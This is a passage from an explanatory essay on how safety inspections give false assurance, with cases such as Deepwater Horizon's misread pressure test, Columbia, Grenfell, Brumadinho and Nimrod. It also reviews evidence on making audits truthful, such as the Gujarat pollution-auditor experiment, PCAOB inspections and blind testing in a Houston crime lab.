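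An insurer could still use the certificate to set prices, and a customer could use it to choose a supplier, because both only need to know which firms are safer. A government that wants to make certification compulsory also needs to know why they are safer. In this example, forcing the careless firms to get certificates would prevent no claims, and the certificate would no longer identify the careful firms. To measure the effect of certification itself, researchers could offer free help with it to a random half of a group of willing firms and compare claims in the two halves.

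## How were failed safety tests read as passes?

In most of the cases so far, the inspection missed the fault. On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, ran a safety test that repeatedly showed that their well was leaking, but they accepted it as a pass. Less than two hours later, gas from the well exploded on the rig and killed 11 people. The rig sank, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped into the sea.

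### What a negative pressure test does

Transocean, a drilling contractor, owned the rig and was drilling the Macondo well for BP. The bottom of the well, 18,360 feet down, ran through rock containing oil and gas under high pressure. During drilling, a dense fluid called mud filled the well, and its weight held the oil and gas back. By 20 April the crew had finished drilling and pumped cement into the bottom to seal it. Before leaving the well for another rig to complete, they had to replace much of the mud with seawater, which is far lighter. While they did so, the cement at the bottom would be the only barrier inside the well.

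A negative pressure test recreates these conditions under control. The crew lower the pressure inside the well below the pressure in the rock and check whether oil or gas leaks in. They pump seawater down the drill pipe, a narrow pipe hanging inside the well, which forces the mud up past the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. They then close a rubber ring in the blowout preventer around the drill pipe, so that the mud above no longer presses on the well. Next they "bleed" the drill pipe, letting fluid out at the rig until the pressure reads zero, and close it again. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero, and nothing flows if they reopen the pipe. If oil or gas is leaking in, the pressure rises or fluid keeps flowing.

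The well had already passed other tests that day. In one, the crew raised the pressure inside it to 2,700 pounds per square inch and held it for 30 minutes. But a plug sat above the cement at the bottom of the well, so the test did not put that cement under pressure. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling explains that only the negative pressure test could check that cement.

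### The readings

The Commission's investigators reconstructed the test from pressure records, witness testimony and interview notes. Just before 5 pm the crew closed the rubber ring, and the pressure in the drill pipe was 2,325 psi. That was about 700 psi higher than it should have been, but apparently nobody had worked out what pressure to expect.

A second pipe, the kill line, ran from the rig to the blowout preventer. The crew brought the drill pipe and the kill line to 1,250 psi and opened the valve that connected the kill line to the well. Since both pipes now led into the same space, their pressures should have stayed equal. Instead, the drill pipe jumped to 1,400 psi and the kill line fell to 645 psi.

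The crew then tried to bleed the pressure in the drill pipe to zero. They could not get it below 260 psi, and when they closed the pipe it rose to 1,262 psi. These readings may have had a harmless cause, because the rubber ring had not sealed properly and heavy fluid was leaking past it into the well. The crew tightened the ring and topped up the fluid above it, and the leak stopped.

On the second attempt they brought the pressure down to zero, but about 15 barrels of seawater ran out, and a sound well would have released three to five. After they closed the pipe, the pressure rose to 773 psi before they started bleeding it again. The leaking ring could no longer account for this. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) concludes that oil or gas probably first entered the well during this attempt.

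Shortly before 6 pm Bob Kaluza, one of BP's two well site leaders on the rig, told the crew to release the pressure through the kill line instead. The drill pipe pressure dropped almost to zero, but the kill line was still spurting water when the crew shut it. Over the next 30 to 40 minutes the drill pipe pressure climbed to 1,400 psi and stayed there. Later analysis showed that this was roughly the pressure to expect if the well had no cement in it.

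### The "bladder effect"

This time the people on the rig floor were worried. According to three BP witnesses, Jason Anderson, a Transocean supervisor, attributed the 1,400 psi to a "bladder effect". The supposed effect was that the heavy mud above the rubber ring pushed down on it, and the ring passed that pressure into the well and up the drill pipe. Anderson reportedly told the well site leaders that "this happens all the time", and the driller said he had seen it too. Transocean disputes these accounts, but its men who took part in the discussion died in the explosion, so the surviving version comes from BP's staff.

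Every industry expert the National Commission's investigators asked said that no such effect exists, and BP found no evidence for it either. Even if it did exist, bleeding the pipes would have removed the extra pressure.

Don Vidrine, the well site leader taking over from Kaluza, insisted on another test, this time with the crew watching the kill line. They made sure it was full, opened it, and got less than a barrel of water, then nothing more for 30 minutes. That result alone would have been a pass, but the pressure on the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi throughout. Vidrine later told BP's interviewers that he kept talking about that pressure for so long that the crew found it funny. He eventually accepted the test, nobody objected, and at about 8 pm the crew started replacing the rest of the mud.

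The kill line was probably blocked. To keep the mud and seawater apart, the crew had pumped a "spacer" fluid between them. BP had chosen to make it from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock. Once that material had been through the well, BP could dump it at sea instead of paying to dispose of it as hazardous waste. The crew used 454 barrels, more than twice the usual amount, and some of it ended up where the kill line enters the blowout preventer. BP's investigators accept that it may have plugged the line, but report that engineers who cut the line in May found no blockage at that point. They think the crew may have left a valve closed instead. In either case, the kill line would have shown zero pressure however badly the well was leaking.

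The kill line test was therefore a false negative. The drill pipe gauge correctly indicated the fault by showing 1,400 psi, but the people reading it explained the pressure away, so a more sensitive test would not have helped much.

Some invented numbers show how much the decision depended on believing in the bladder effect. Suppose the crew were 95% sure of the cement before the test, a blocked kill line would hide one leak in 20, and a sound well would leave 1,400 psi on the drill pipe only once in 1,000 tests. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a leak is then 72%, even if the kill line shows no sign of one. But if half of all sound wells show that pressure, because it "happens all the time", the chance is only 0.5%. Someone who believed Anderson could therefore reason correctly and still reach a disastrous conclusion.

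BP and the National Commission disagree about why the test moved to the kill line. BP says the well site leader stopped the test because he noticed that the government permit specified the kill line. The Commission doubts that this was the only reason, because the team had already departed from the permit in other ways. It thinks Vidrine was also uneasy about the drill pipe. If so, his concern was justified, but he then relied on the kill line, which gave a misleading result.

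### Missing procedures and criteria

The crew had no written figure to compare with the 1,400 psi. Their most detailed instructions came from an engineer at M-I SWACO, the drilling fluid supplier, who was mainly working out how much fluid to pump. The final version of his instructions said only "conduct negative test" about the test itself. Nobody had written down how much fluid should come out, what counted as a pass, or what to do after a failure. "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails," Kaluza admitted.

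The problem went beyond one rig. The National Commission found that neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and that Transocean did not train its crews to run or interpret it. Federal regulators did not require the test at all. An independent expert had to look up the procedure in an academic text. BP agrees that the guidelines gave no expected volumes or pass criteria, and says the test therefore relied more heavily on the competence of the BP and Transocean leaders on the rig.

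Those leaders could have phoned for help, and both companies expected them to if they were unsure. The Commission found no sign that anyone called about the 1,400 psi before accepting the test, and no policy at either company requiring the crew to report the result ashore. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) adds that the rig was sending its data ashore, but apparently nobody in authority there had to examine the results before work continued. Transocean's handbook, which BP's investigators cite, told the crew to consult the "manager" about whether the barriers had passed suitable tests but did not make clear who the manager was.

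### Columbia, Grenfell and Brumadinho

Engineers working for NASA also discounted an alarming result, though they had more reason to. When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, the engineers estimated the damage using a model called Crater, which predicted that the foam could have gone through the wing's protective tiles. They played this down because Crater usually overstated damage. But it had done so for much smaller pieces of debris, and nobody knew whether it would also overstate the damage from a piece hundreds of times larger. Some engineers wanted photographs of the wing, but managers did not try to get them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

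The fatal hole was probably in the front edge of the wing, which has panels of a different material instead of tiles, so Crater's prediction of tile damage was about the wrong part. The prediction was weaker evidence than the pressure on the drill pipe, but it was still a good reason to look at the wing.

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. Arconic, which made the tower's plastic-cored cladding panels, had tested them both riveted flat and folded into trays called cassettes. The reassuring results came from the riveted panels, but the tower was clad in cassettes, which had done far worse. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that Arconic had deliberately concealed how dangerous the cassettes were.

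Most of the tower's insulation came from another company, Celotex. The insulation had passed a large fire test in 2014, but Celotex's marketing did not mention that the tested wall included extra fire-resistant boards. That wall also had cement-based outer cladding, so even an honest pass would not have covered the same insulation behind Arconic's panels. Unlike Vidrine, the designers and builders had no alarming reading to explain away, but they needed to ask whether the tested wall matched the one they were building.

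In January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. Four months earlier, engineers from the inspection company TÜV SÜD had declared it stable, even though they had calculated a worryingly low safety factor. The safety factor is the strength of the dam divided by the load on it, and a dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. The engineers got 1.09 for the case in which the wet waste suddenly loses strength and flows like a liquid.

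One of the engineers had warned colleagues by email that the figure would probably fall below the minimum of 1.3, in which case, strictly speaking, they could not sign. He also predicted that Vale, the mine's owner, would press them to sign anyway. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse. As on the Deepwater Horizon, there was a warning before the disaster, but the engineers at Brumadinho had a numerical minimum to check their figure against.

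### What could the crew have known?

Investigators studied the Deepwater Horizon's pressure records knowing that the well had blown out, so they had the same hindsight as radiologists re-reading an old X-ray. Even so, they disagree about how clear the readings were. The National Commission says the readings "were not ambiguous", the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council call them "inconclusive and confusing", and BP says they indicated a "failed or inconclusive test". But an inconclusive test is not a pass, so on all three accounts the crew lacked the evidence they needed that the cement was holding.

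The crew could have got better evidence that evening. Other BP well site leaders routinely calculated the expected pressures and volumes before a test, and a simple calculation would have shown that 15 barrels was too much. The crew could also have pumped the stray spacer out of the way and started again. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council think bleeding the drill pipe once more at the end would probably have revealed the leak. There was time, because reopening the rubber ring after the test let the weight of the mud hold the well back again. By BP's reconstruction, oil and gas did not start flowing into the well until 8:52 pm, after the crew had pumped in more seawater.

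Another check would have been a bond log, in which an instrument lowered into the well examines the cement. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Interim Report on Causes of the Deepwater Horizon Oil Rig Blowout* (2010) lists the failure to run one, despite the odd test results, among the decisions that may have contributed to the accident. But according to their final report, the instrument could not have reached the lowest section of the cement.

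The crew could not see directly that the kill line was blocked, although the different pressures in two connected pipes gave them reason to suspect it. Kaluza and a BP trainee both seem to have sincerely believed that the well was sealed. Kaluza was still calling the test results "rock solid" a week after the blowout. The trainee asked about the bladder effect that evening, accepted Anderson's answer, and decided only on later reflection that it made no sense.

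Written pass criteria might have changed the decision, depending on what they required. Kaluza and Vidrine both described a pass in terms of whether fluid flowed, without mentioning pressure. If BP had made that the written rule, the kill line test would have met it. A better rule would have required zero pressure on every pipe open to the well. Vidrine would then have had to openly overrule a failed test to go ahead with 1,400 psi on the drill pipe. He was already uneasy enough to ask for another test, so he would probably have phoned ashore first.

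A phone call might not have been enough, though. Shortly before 9 pm, Mark Hafle, a BP engineer in Houston, happened to call the rig and spoke to Vidrine. Hafle had the well's data on his screen and could have looked up the pressures from the test. Vidrine told him there had been a problem with the test but they had resolved it, and the work went on.

The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council recommend setting pass criteria in advance and having a competent, independent authority review each result almost as soon as it comes in. The reviewer would also need to be willing to reject a result. The engineers at Brumadinho were outsiders who knew the minimum safety factor, and they still signed the declaration that the dam was stable.

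## How does a partial check become a belief in safety?

The Deepwater Horizon's crew and the soldiers who carried the ADE 651 both became more confident than their evidence allowed, but for different reasons. The crew explained away a gauge reading that showed the leak, while the soldiers' device could not detect anything. A remedy that would have helped one group would have done little for the other.

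### How it happens

The people who carry out a check usually know what they left out, but readers further along may see only the verdict. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes how this happened with the batteries of the Boeing 787. In 2006 the supplier, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through one battery cell to cause a short circuit. It concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit would not spread to other cells or start a fire. The battery was a development unit, and the test was not run at the highest operating temperature. Thales, which designed the subsystem, based its risk assessment on GS Yuasa's figures. Boeing relied on Thales, and the American aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's work without finding the problem. Each review made the conclusion look better supported, but the evidence was still a single test. The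 resulting estimate was that the fleet would fly for millions of hours before a battery gave off smoke, but two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours.

Sometimes nobody has measured a check's sensitivity. GS Yuasa also scanned every finished battery for debris and wrinkles, and rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner's settings were too coarse to show either kind of defect. Scanning a single battery with a planted wrinkle could have revealed this at the start.

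The inspected party can also shape what the inspector sees, as Wirecard's managers did with their trustees' letters. This doesn't require dishonesty, and the local staff who tested American airport screeners with the same familiar bag may have meant no harm.

People may also work on the measure instead of the fault. The clearest example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. Eighteen months before the fire, the aircraft's manufacturers had finished its "safety case", a document meant to argue from evidence that the risks are under control. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that this work had taken nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers", according to extracts in the London Review of Books'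 *Normalisation of deviance*.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. According to the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the safety case then became a paperwork exercise. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, adds that 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with when the manufacturers handed over the safety case. The engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

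People can explain away a warning, as happened on the Deepwater Horizon. A result can also go out of date. LiteLLM's September security report may have been accurate, but the company loosened a rule in October. A clean result can also lead people to relax other safeguards. American regulators, for example, let banks hold less capital against AAA securities.

### Which explanation fits which case?

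Another case in the table, from Rae and Alexander, is the Australian government's 2009 programme to pay for insulation in private homes. Four young installers died, two of them electrocuted while stapling foil insulation. Officials had heard about similar deaths in New Zealand, but the programme's risk register never included the danger. Auditors inspected fewer than 1% of the early installations, mainly to look for fraud. Officials still told the minister that the programme had a "comprehensive risk assessment".

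In the table, "main" marks the best explanation of each case, "part" marks something that contributed, and "possible" marks something the evidence leaves open. A blank means only that there is no good evidence.

| Case | Scope lost | Sensitivity unmeasured | Inspected party shapes the view | Effort aimed at the measure | Warning explained away | Result out of date | Safeguards displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
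| CrowdStrike | Main | | | | | | Part |
| Boeing 787 batteries | Main | Part | | | | | |
| Home insulation | Main | | | | Part | | |
| Bowel screening | Main | | | | | Part | Part |
| AAA mortgage securities | | Main | Part | | | Part | Part |
| Polygraph screening | | Main | | | | | |
| ADE 651 | | Main | | | Part | | |
| Wirecard | Part | | Main | | Part | | |
| Grenfell cladding | Part | | Main | | | | |
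| TSA's local covert tests | | | Main | | | | |
| Nimrod | | | Part | Main | Part | | |
| Deepwater Horizon | | | | | Main | | |
| Columbia | | Part | | | Main | | |
| Brumadinho | | | Possible | | Main | | |
| LiteLLM, October attack | | | | | | Main | |
| Target | Possible | | | | Possible | Possible | |

Some of these choices are debatable. Even without commercial pressure, the rating agencies would have had no record of how their models performed in a nationwide fall in house prices, although many people would blame the AAA ratings mainly on the banks that paid for them. Target has no main explanation because nobody has established whether its defences were already weak when the assessor passed them. Delve is left out because the allegations against it remain unproven.

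Displaced safeguards are not the main explanation in any of the cases. This is partly a matter of logic, since someone who drops a precaution because of a clean result already believes too much. Dropping it makes the mistake more harmful but doesn't cause it.

### Probative blindness

Rae and Alexander call a safety activity "probatively blind" if it gives people "confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". False assurance is a state of mind, whereas probative blindness is a property of an activity as done by particular people on a particular occasion, so the same test can be probatively blind on one occasion and informative on another.

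They studied the official reports on four accidents: the 787 batteries, the home insulation deaths, Deepwater Horizon and Columbia. They listed the safety activities in each and set aside those that nobody carried out, those never meant to reveal danger, those irrelevant to the accident, and those that changed people's minds but led to no effective action. They classed the remaining activities as blind.

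In some of these cases the analysts failed to find the hazard, and in others they found it but blamed the test. Before BP's contractors pumped cement into the Macondo well, three laboratory tests had shown that the mixture was unstable, and each time people attributed the result to a problem with the test. Managers may also hold bad news to a stricter standard of proof than good news. NASA's managers asked engineers to prove that the foam strike on Columbia was dangerous, instead of asking for proof that it was safe. People can also leave out uncertainty when they summarise someone else's work.

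Columbia is also an example of mistaking "not found" for "not present". Before the shuttle mission that preceded Columbia's last flight, NASA staff calculated a 99% chance that no foam would break off the part of the fuel tank in question. They had left out several known losses and assumed that the foam had stayed in place on flights where nobody had recorded its condition. Investigators later put the chance of losing foam there at about 10%, not 1%.

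This work suggests that a check's sensitivity should account for how people interpret the result. Suppose a gauge detects 95% of leaks, but the crew accepts a bad reading as a real leak only one time in ten. The gauge and crew together then have a sensitivity of 9.5%. If one well in ten leaks and the crew never raises a false alarm, a verdict of "no leak" lowers the probability of a leak only from 10% to about 9.1%.

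Rae and Alexander identify blind activities by looking for those that left the organisation's beliefs unchanged, but a good test of a sound well also leaves everyone believing that the well is sound. The more important question is whether a bad result would have changed anyone's mind, which is harder to observe. They also assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, because they can't tell an honest mistake from negligence by the record of someone's actions. They acknowledge that some language in the official report on Columbia suggests that managers knowingly accepted the risk. Brumadinho would fit their idea badly, because at least one of the engineers who examined the dam knew that its safety factor was too low, and it was the people relying on the engineers' signatures who had the false assurance.

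### Ritual, routine and incompetence

Michael Power, an accounting professor, offers another explanation in *The Audit Society*. He starts from the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, when medical, environmental and teaching audits joined financial ones, and he calls these audits "rituals of verification". Governments and managers want organisations to be accountable, and outsiders can most easily check whether an organisation has procedures and keeps records of following them. Organisations therefore produce more records, and a satisfactory audit reassures people even if nobody has looked closely at the work itself. Power later conceded that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support, and that researchers still had to show that this growth was not just British.

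The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The joint's rubber seals were not supposed to be damaged in flight. When some came back scorched, engineers analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and approved the next launch. Similar damage then looked normal, and somewhat worse damage looked like a small step. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". Haddon-Cave uses her phrase for the Nimrod's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which alarmed nobody. The reason may be one that Sandman (2015) gives in *Warning, or False Alarm*. People who already know that something often causes accidents see a near miss as a warning, whereas people who don't know how dangerous it is take it as evidence that the risk is low.

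In Power's account, false assurance can arise without any warning sign. The auditor can follow every rule and see nothing odd, because the records she checks contain little information about the danger. In Vaughan's account, people see the evidence but come to interpret it differently over several years. Her idea fits the Columbia foam case very well, but it fits the Deepwater Horizon less well, because the crew accepted the 1,400 psi reading within a few hours.

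Accounts differ most sharply over how much to blame individuals. The Nimrod inquiry called the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency and cynicism" and named people it held responsible. Rae and Alexander think that incompetence is as much a symptom as a cause, and that different people in the same position would probably have made the same errors.

Rae and Alexander's view has some historical support. Witnesses at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash made many of the same complaints about railway safety cases several years before the Nimrod fire, as Haddon-Cave acknowledges. In June 2026 ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, still listed a "good news culture" and "an underlying assumption of safety" among the typical symptoms of a poor safety case. When different people in different industries keep making the same mistake, their circumstances are probably part of the cause.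 That doesn't excuse everyone, since some people do the job well under the same pressures. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly.

### Do people drop other precautions?

People who feel safe may take less care, an effect that researchers call risk compensation and have studied mostly in drivers. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American rules requiring safer cars had not reduced road deaths overall, because drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. But in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws saved lives, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered other people more.

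The best-known evidence for compensation comes from a taxi company in Munich that fitted anti-lock brakes to some of its cars in the 1980s. These taxis had about as many accidents as the others, and observers who didn't know which cars had the new brakes saw riskier driving in the ones that did. One possible reason for the difference from seat belts is that drivers can feel better brakes working every day, while a seat belt does nothing noticeable until a crash. On the whole, these studies show that people sometimes compensate, but not that compensation usually cancels out the benefit.

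They are also only indirect evidence about inspections, because better brakes make a car safer, whereas a clean result only changes what people believe about the danger. If the result is informative, relaxing a little may be sensible. The medical evidence is more direct, and it is also mixed. The trials that Cooper and colleagues reviewed found little change in people's habits after a negative screening test, but some of the cancer patients whom Barnett and colleagues interviewed said that a negative result had contributed to their delay in seeing a doctor.

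The strongest evidence that partial checks replace other safeguards comes from rules and procedures. The lower capital requirements for AAA securities applied to every bank that used them, including those with cautious managers. CrowdStrike's procedure was to test the first rule of each new type and rely on that result instead of testing later ones. By contrast, the polygraph committee warned that agencies might relax their other precautions, but did not show that any had.

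People can also drop a safeguard before the check they are relying on has produced a result. According to Rae and Alexander, a team that could have run a bond log, an instrument survey of the cement, was waiting on the Deepwater Horizon. BP followed a decision tree, sent the team back to shore, and relied on the negative pressure test, which the crew had not yet run.

### Cases that ended badly

Most of these cases are known because something went wrong, so they show how false assurance can happen but not how often it does. Suppose crews explain away an odd reading at 1,000 wells, and ten of those wells blow out. An investigator who studies only the ten blowouts will find an ignored warning every time, but she won't see the 990 wells where crews did the same thing and nothing happened. If she knew about them, she might still condemn the habit, but she would put its chance of ending in a blowout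 at 1%.

Accident reports are also biased in the other direction. They leave out most cases where people trusted a useless test of something that happened to be safe, because nobody investigates when there is no accident.

Rae and Alexander chose their four accidents partly because official reports already discussed people's beliefs about safety. They call their claims about causes "cautious hypotheses", yet conclude that the conditions behind probative blindness exist in "many, if not the majority" of organisations that run safety-critical systems. Four accidents can't establish that, though it may be true. They accept that someone must study safety work where no accident has happened. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science* (2020), Rae, Provan and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should mainly study everyday work rather than accidents.

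The same gap affects judgements about safety cases. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write that there is little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases. The Nimrod's safety case shows that one can be worthless, but it doesn't show what proportion are.

A few other sources are less exposed to this objection because their evidence didn't depend on a disaster. Undercover testers carried fake bombs through airport checkpoints whether or not anyone had attacked a plane, and the screening trials followed healthy people as well as sick ones. But the covert tests measured only what screeners missed. Measuring false assurance would also require asking passengers or officials how much they thought the screeners caught.

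Rae and Alexander suggest counting how often safety activities significantly change a design or the way people operate it. A team whose reviews never change anything would deserve a closer look, although its designs might already be good.

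## What has made inspections more truthful?

Accident reports can suggest remedies but rarely show whether they work, because nobody runs the same rig or airline with and without them. Economists came close to making that comparison in the Indian state of Gujarat, with the auditors who measure factory pollution.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken, and the regulator thought so little of the reports that it gave them only a cursory review.

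### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

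Late that year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had not expected the checks. The first two rows of the table come from the study, and the last two are calculated from them, assuming that auditors never reported a violation where the engineers found none.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
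| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance of a violation after a clean reading | 34% | 8% |

Under the old rules, 29% of readings were false reports of compliance. A clean reading lowered the chance of a violation only from 44% to 34%, so the regulator learned very little from it. The new rules cut the share of false reports by about 80%.

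Under the old rules, auditors reported chimney dust just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, at 73% of plants, but the engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. The engineers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Auditors who only wanted to flatter their clients would have had no reason to hide those. Duflo and colleagues think it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure.

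Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules. The results therefore aren't explained by better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, though. Auditors still put 39% of the dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

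Mainly the dirtiest plants cleaned up, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment if reports were honest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were under one and a half times the limit. More truthful reports would probably have changed little if the regulator had never punished anyone.

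The experiment can't show how much each part of the package contributed. Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat measurements all began together, and the researchers had too few plants to test them separately. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor could look for a lenient one, even if someone else paid the fee. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began a year later, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. But the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else that changed that year may explain the jump.

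The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Gujarat's old system was also unusually bad, so the same reforms would have less to correct where auditors already take most of their measurements honestly.

### Inspecting the auditors

Researchers who study company audits in America have not been able to assign auditors at random, so they have looked for natural experiments. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, must by law inspect every firm that audits a company registered with the US securities regulator, wherever the firm is based. Some foreign governments refuse to allow its inspections. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) used these refusals to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not.

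Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls than auditors whose governments barred foreign inspectors. The difference held in countries with and without their own audit regulator. He describes it as an association, since a government that bars foreign inspectors may differ from others in many ways that affect audits. More warnings are also an improvement only if the companies deserve them.

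DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, deal with both problems better. American auditors of large companies give a separate opinion on the client's internal controls, the checks meant to keep its accounts accurate. The PCAOB's criticism of this work varied by firm and by year, so DeFond and Lennox could see how each firm's opinions changed with the criticism it received, after allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

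Firms that received more criticism later issued more adverse opinions, to clients that warranted them. Their fees also rose, which is consistent with the auditors doing more work. The comparison isn't an experiment, however, and inspectors favour risky audits, so correcting the faults they find may not improve the rest of a firm's work. DeFond and Lennox also point out that a firm may resist correcting its faults because higher fees and adverse opinions both make a client more likely to dismiss it, whereas a Gujarat plant could not dismiss its auditor under the new rules.

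Inspection may improve audits that the inspectors never see. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign audit firms' clients in 55 countries. These clients' shares were not listed in America, so their audits were outside the PCAOB's remit. The audits improved after the firm's first inspection, and by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. One explanation is that the firms changed their general methods.

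But auditors can also save their effort for the audits that someone will check. Audit firms inspect some of their own audits, and *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* finds that teams can often predict which ones the firm will pick. They work harder on those, which makes a good rating more likely, and return to their old level of effort once they get one. A good rating therefore reflects more care than the team takes in other years. After a bad rating, the team works harder on that client's later audits.

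Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked at investors instead. The PCAOB's inspections reached companies at different times, depending on who audited them and when their financial years ended. Once a company's auditor came under the inspection regime, its share price responded more strongly to unexpected earnings. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, but they could have responded the same way to false assurance. The result is reassuring only alongside evidence, such as DeFond and Lennox's, that the audits themselves improved.

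### Mock cases in a Houston crime laboratory

Crime laboratories have to test their analysts to keep their accreditation, but the analysts usually know they are being tested. Kelley, Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing?*, found that one such fingerprint test used clear prints and was not especially challenging. Gardner, Kelley and Pan, in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing*, add that examiners may behave differently during tests than in ordinary casework. In a 1977 national study, laboratories received both announced and disguised samples, and they had more misses and more false alarms on the disguised ones.

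*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center began to slip mock cases into its analysts' normal work in 2015. Staff from a separate quality division invent a suspect with a computer-generated name and get a real case number from the police system. They might fill blood tubes with a known amount of alcohol, or press a volunteer's fingers onto a crowbar. The evidence goes through the police property room in police packaging, and the request for analysis names a real officer who has agreed to this. The laboratory aims for mock cases to equal about 5% of its monthly casework.

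Analysts recognized 51 of the 901 mock cases completed by the end of 2018 as mock. Some police forms were written too neatly, so quality staff began filling them out with their nondominant hand. One analyst noticed prints on a crowbar where nobody would hold it. The laboratory gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for a correct detection and fines them $1 for a wrong guess. This makes analysts more suspicious, but it helps the quality division learn what to fix.

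The analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily by the laboratory's own criteria. They completed 381 blood alcohol cases, so the rule of three puts the error rate for that test below about 0.8%. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of the early samples contained no alcohol, so the program tested for false alarms as well as misses.

The mock cases also exposed faults that an announced test of one analytical step would have missed. In one drugs case, the police had ticked a box on the form to request fingerprinting as well, but a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked it, and the drug analysis made fingerprinting impossible. In another case, an analyst copied only parts of some text messages from a phone. The laboratory added another check of the forms and rewrote its phone procedure, although it apparently counted both cases as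 satisfactory.

"Satisfactory" needs similar care in firearms work, where examiners judge whether the same gun fired two bullets or two cartridge cases. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 mock cases. Examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a true match. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer, and the laboratory doesn't count that as an error. They recognised 69% of true matches but only 26% of true non-matches.

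Different guns had fired the items in 27% of the mock comparisons overall, but in 47% of those that examiners called inconclusive. An inconclusive answer was therefore evidence against a match in this set. This matters in court because jurors might take "inconclusive" to mean a weak match. Announced firearms tests would not have revealed the pattern, since they rarely call for an inconclusive answer. The rates in real cases may differ because the laboratory deliberately made many of the mock cases hard.

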